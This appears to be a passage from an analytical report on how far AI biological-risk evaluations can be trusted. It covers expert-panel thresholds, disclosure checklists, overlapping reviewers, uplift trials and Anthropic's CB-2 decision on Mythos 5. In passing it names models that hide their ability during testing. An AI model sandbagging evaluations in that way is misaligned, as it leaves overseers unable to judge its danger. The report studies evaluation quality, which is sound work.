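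Most of this work calls for people who can run secure networks and respond to incidents, and they are much easier to find than people who can break into a hardened browser. The large security workforce could therefore help prevent another failure of this kind, if evaluators hire for those jobs as well as for hacking. Evaluators would also need more than 72 hours, and whether they get it depends partly on the developers who set the release dates.

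## How far the biological results can be trusted

On SecureBio's virology test, Astra scored 55.8%, while the 36 virologists in the baseline averaged 22.1%. To draw a conclusion about weapons from these scores, a developer has to assume that the model worked out its answers instead of remembering them, and that the virologists were typical of experts in their field and tried hard. It also has to assume that good answers on a screen help a person working in a laboratory, and that laboratory work is the step at which a real attacker would otherwise fail.

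Someone who was 80% sure of each assumption, given the ones before it, would be only about 41% sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). This helps explain why biosecurity specialists can remain undecided about a model that scores more than twice as high as the experts. The model may still be unsafe, because it might help an attacker in a way nobody tested. In cyber, a working exploit makes most of these assumptions unnecessary.

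The shortage of specialists weakens this reasoning in two places. A small panel gives only a rough idea of what experts can do, and few people know enough about past attempts at biological attacks to judge where the next attacker would fail.

### What a panel of 12 can show

OpenAI set the threshold for its test on unpublished laboratory procedures at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from a panel of 12 scientists. This threshold estimates the true mark, the score that only the top fifth of all comparable scientists would reach. If the 12 were a random sample, each had an 80% chance of scoring below the true mark, and the number who did so, K, follows a binomial distribution.

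If K is between 7 and 11, the true mark lies between the panel's seventh-lowest score and its highest. The probability of this is:

P(7 ≤ K ≤ 11) = 1 − P(K = 12) − P(K ≤ 6) ≈ 1 − 0.069 − 0.019 ≈ 0.91

Twelve scores are enough to place the true mark in the top half of the panel with about 91% confidence, but not much more precisely. In about 7% of 12-person panels, everyone would score below the true mark, so even the best score would be too low a threshold. With 36 people, a similar calculation puts the true mark between the 25th-lowest and 33rd-lowest scores, a range covering a quarter of the panel instead of half.

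How much this matters depends on how far apart the top scientists' scores are. If the best six of the 12 scored between 30% and 45%, Astra's 48.4% would beat the true mark wherever it lay in that range. If they scored between 30% and 60%, Astra might have fallen short of the mark. In either case, it would be unclear whether a model that scored 38% had beaten it.

The calculation also makes the panel look more reliable than it is, because the experts are not chosen at random. They are people the organisers could find who had spare time and accepted the pay. If they were less able or less motivated than most specialists, the threshold is too low and models look more dangerous than they are. If the organisers recruited the best people they knew, the error goes the other way. Recruiting another 100 people by the same method would narrow the statistical range but would not remove this bias.

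### What developers disclose

Outsiders could judge a panel better if developers described it fully. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed what eight AI developers had published by June 2025. Four of the developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not said whether they ran biological evaluations, though xAI has since done so.

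Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found that models had quickly saturated most of the public sets. Of the three used most often, only the Virology Capabilities Test could still distinguish between leading models.

Developers gave so little detail about their other evaluations that Ho and Berg mostly had to take the results on trust. In Anthropic's 2025 trial of attack planning with Claude Opus 4, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and one of the thresholds for serious concern was five times that baseline, or 125%. Scores may have been able to exceed 100%, but Anthropic's report didn't give the range. It is hard to see how publishing the highest possible score could have helped an attacker, though publishing the marking scheme might have.

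Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the evidence couldn't rule out the danger either.

After consulting 23 experts, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* to make such reports easier to assess. It has 28 criteria, though some are alternatives that never apply to the same test. To meet them, a developer has to report how many questions a test has, how it recruited and tested the human baseline, how uncertain the score is, and which safeguards were active. The developer also has to report what evidence would have overturned the conclusion, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. STREAM covers only the quality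 of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a poor test.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025. Anthropic's report on Opus 4 at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria for its best-described test, a smaller share than OpenAI's report met for its own. All three reports missed the same seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers got the best performance out of the model, and stating what would have changed the conclusion.

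Missing details can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report on o3 gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on the virology test, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, with one correct choice per question. On the version SecureBio later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The comparison is now more than a year old, and reporting already seemed to be getting more detailed when it was written. Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5 is fairly open in places. For an RNA sequence design task, it gives the time limits, the number of attempts and the source of the 57 human participants. For its conclusion about novel weapons, the report lists evidence on both sides but doesn't name a result that would have reversed the decision.

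### The same people in several roles

The people who scrutinise these tests often come from the same small group that writes them. Two of STREAM's eight authors worked at SecureBio, and one of them, Seth Donoughe, also gave feedback on Ho and Berg's review. The three people who scored the developers' reports against STREAM had all helped write STREAM. They did send their assessments to the companies for comment and acknowledged that reasonable observers might score some items differently.

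The overlap predates the current tests. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic ran three of them, and Gryphon Scientific took part in all three, so their findings were less independent than a reader might have assumed. SecureBio is now similarly central. It writes tests, runs them on unreleased models and, according to its *2025 in Review* (2026), briefs senior decision-makers on how to interpret such evaluations.

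None of this suggests bad faith, and excluding everyone with a connection to the field would leave few competent reviewers. The danger is that these specialists share a mistake. If most of them wrongly believed that novices fail mainly at troubleshooting, they would write troubleshooting questions, set thresholds for them and approve one another's choices. Their results would agree, and outsiders might take the agreement as confirmation.

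### How to check what nobody can publish

The more closely a test matches a real threat, the stronger the case for keeping its questions private, and showing them to even a few more people carries a risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the danger from all the company's models. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough to get unfiltered answers. Its review of the contractor chats found no clearly concerning misuse, but the episode is still a reason to vet reviewers carefully and give each of them only what they need.

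STREAM proposes that the developer give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the public report. For a sample question, the developer can often black out the pathogen's name and leave the rest readable.

An evaluator also needs rules that stop clients from using security as a reason to withhold bad results. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its reports before publication, but does not let them remove unfavourable findings, and it states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also keeps some questions private. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on the private ones, it may have learned the shared ones in training.

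Anthropic has already let outsiders check withheld evidence in another field. It gave METR (2026), the nonprofit that investigated its cyber incidents, unpublished material to review the part of its February 2026 Risk Report on AI systems automating research. METR published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. The public still had to trust METR, but it learned that someone who had seen the evidence was unconvinced. A biological reviewer could publish the same kind of verdict without revealing any test questions.

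### What the questions leave out

Full disclosure would not show whether a test measures the right thing. Peppin and colleagues argued that information is only an early step towards an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and then has to produce the agent and spread it. They found that chatbots gave no significant help, but this came from models of 2023 and early 2024, so it is weak evidence about today's models. Their objection to the method still applies to newer models, because an attacker with perfect answers would still have to do the physical work.

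Some questions also poorly represent the problems an attacker would face. Ho and Berg pointed out that an attacker given one of FutureHouse's faulty procedures could look up the correct published version.

Ho and Berg took the sceptics' two main arguments seriously without fully accepting them. The first is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which written tests hardly measure. They replied that expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. The second is that attackers need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. This offers less protection against the many people who already have access to one.

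Others think the tests make AI look too safe. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warned that assessments that assume tacit knowledge is a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His success shows that a determined person can sometimes do without training, but growing a virus poses different problems from making a chemical. Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax despite having trained scientists and far more money, but two cases can't establish how much tacit knowledge matters.

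### A ranking of evidence

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts much of the criticism but argues that tests are still worth having. It ranks evidence in four tiers, from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model alone, uplift trials in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Even after an attack or near miss, investigators would struggle to prove that the attacker needed AI. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases up to August 2026, includes some biological misuse that the company disrupted, but none of those cases involved its most capable class of models.

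SecureBio argues that critics who dismiss tests for being imperfect are comparing them with evidence that nobody can produce for every release. It estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. It likens the tests to experiments on cells in drug development, which researchers use to decide what to try on people. SecureBio has an interest in this argument because it earns part of its income from such tests, but it also lists their faults at length, including leaked answers, models that hide their ability, and the poorly understood link between a score and real harm.

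SecureBio's best point is that a low score can rule out a danger. A model that still lacks basic knowledge after testers have done all they can to get good answers is unlikely to be much help to an attacker. A high score is much harder to interpret, as Ho and Berg also found. Leading models now far outscore the expert panel on the virology test, so the test can no longer rule out that they would help a novice. It can still show whether a new model is better than the last one, but not whether either is dangerous.

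### What a null result can show

An uplift trial directly tests whether good answers from AI help people in the lab. In the 2025 trial with 153 novices, AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the core tasks. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published counts, runs from a success rate ten percentage points lower with AI to one seven points higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 couldn't turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, but it can't rule out that AI doubled their small chance of success.

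SecureBio considers this the only trial so far that was large enough, and warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when the trial could not have detected the risk. Ho and Berg noted that laboratory trials can overstate the risk, because participants get a working laboratory that an attacker might never obtain, or understate it, because participants have less time and motivation than a determined group.

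A null result also becomes less informative as models improve, because a more capable model might help novices even if an earlier one didn't. When a trial does find a benefit, a more capable successor without safeguards will probably provide it too. The null result from 2025 is therefore weak evidence about Mythos 5, which Anthropic released almost a year after the trial began.

SecureBio proposes using the records of a trial to make later tests more informative. For example, if several participants failed because the model overlooked a common mistake in growing cells, researchers could write a question about that mistake and put it to each new model. If scores on such questions tracked success in the laboratory, developers could run an expensive trial once a year and use cheap tests in between. Nobody has yet shown that the scores would track success, and the first trial had so few successes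 that there is little to compare the scores with.

### The decision on Mythos 5

By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded from tests and trials that Mythos 5 was close to CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but did not reach it. The company called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models.

Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence for crossing the threshold came from an earlier version of the exercise on protecting crops from an engineered fungus, which had six teams. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist did better than all three with a plant disease specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model could let a generalist replace a specialist on some tasks.

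The exercise was too small to show this with much confidence. If luck alone decided the order of the six teams, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also had Mythos 5, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. The result does suggest that specialists had no large advantage once everyone was using the model.

But experts also found that the model seldom produced original ideas and often had poor strategic judgment. It sometimes identified a flaw in a plan and went ahead anyway. Five teams used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic also couldn't make the model's biological designs to test them, so its evidence on both sides was mostly expert opinion about documents.

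The wording of the CB-2 threshold also affected the decision, because a model has to replace a scarce specialist to reach it. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded team that already had experts, and materially improve its chances of developing a novel weapon. A model can therefore make such a weapon more likely and still remain below the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi criticised the revised definition for considering only whether a model can replace experts.

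Anthropic's decision seems defensible, but another group of experts could reasonably have made the opposite one. That might have made only a modest practical difference, because Anthropic restricted advanced biology in the public version of the model anyway and reserved full access for vetted users.

### Who could check it

At Anthropic, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides. Deloitte, Dyno Therapeutics and Frontier Design Group supplied evidence on Mythos 5. METR tested whether the model could automate AI research, and its conclusion was consistent with Anthropic's. But the report describes no such outside check on the decision about novel weapons.

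The question came up again in September with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". This time outsiders reviewed the decision. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* agreed that the model probably fell short, but it was based only on public evidence. It noted that the decision depended heavily on human judgments that may have come from fewer than ten experts. It also suggested that one automated test understated the model's ability, since the human participants had, by its estimate, two to ten times the model's resources. A reviewer with Anthropic's unpublished data could have tried to settle that point.

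Nobody has forced Anthropic to allow an outside review. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal system requiring outside audits or review before release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report. According to thezvi, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, which covers Mythos 5.

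MCNAIR's reviewers wanted an independent assessor to see all the unpublished data behind the decision, put follow-up questions to Anthropic and publish a conclusion. They cited a SecureBio report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of how this could work. SecureBio has the knowledge, but it wrote some of the tests Anthropic used. The British and American government institutes are more commercially independent of Anthropic.

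Some of the checking needs few biologists. A statistician could examine how large the panels were, how they were recruited and how closely the graders agreed, without seeing anything dangerous. A second set of vetted experts could then regrade the six crop plans without knowing the first grades or which teams had specialists. If they ranked the teams differently, Anthropic would know that its strongest evidence for CB-2 depended on who did the grading.
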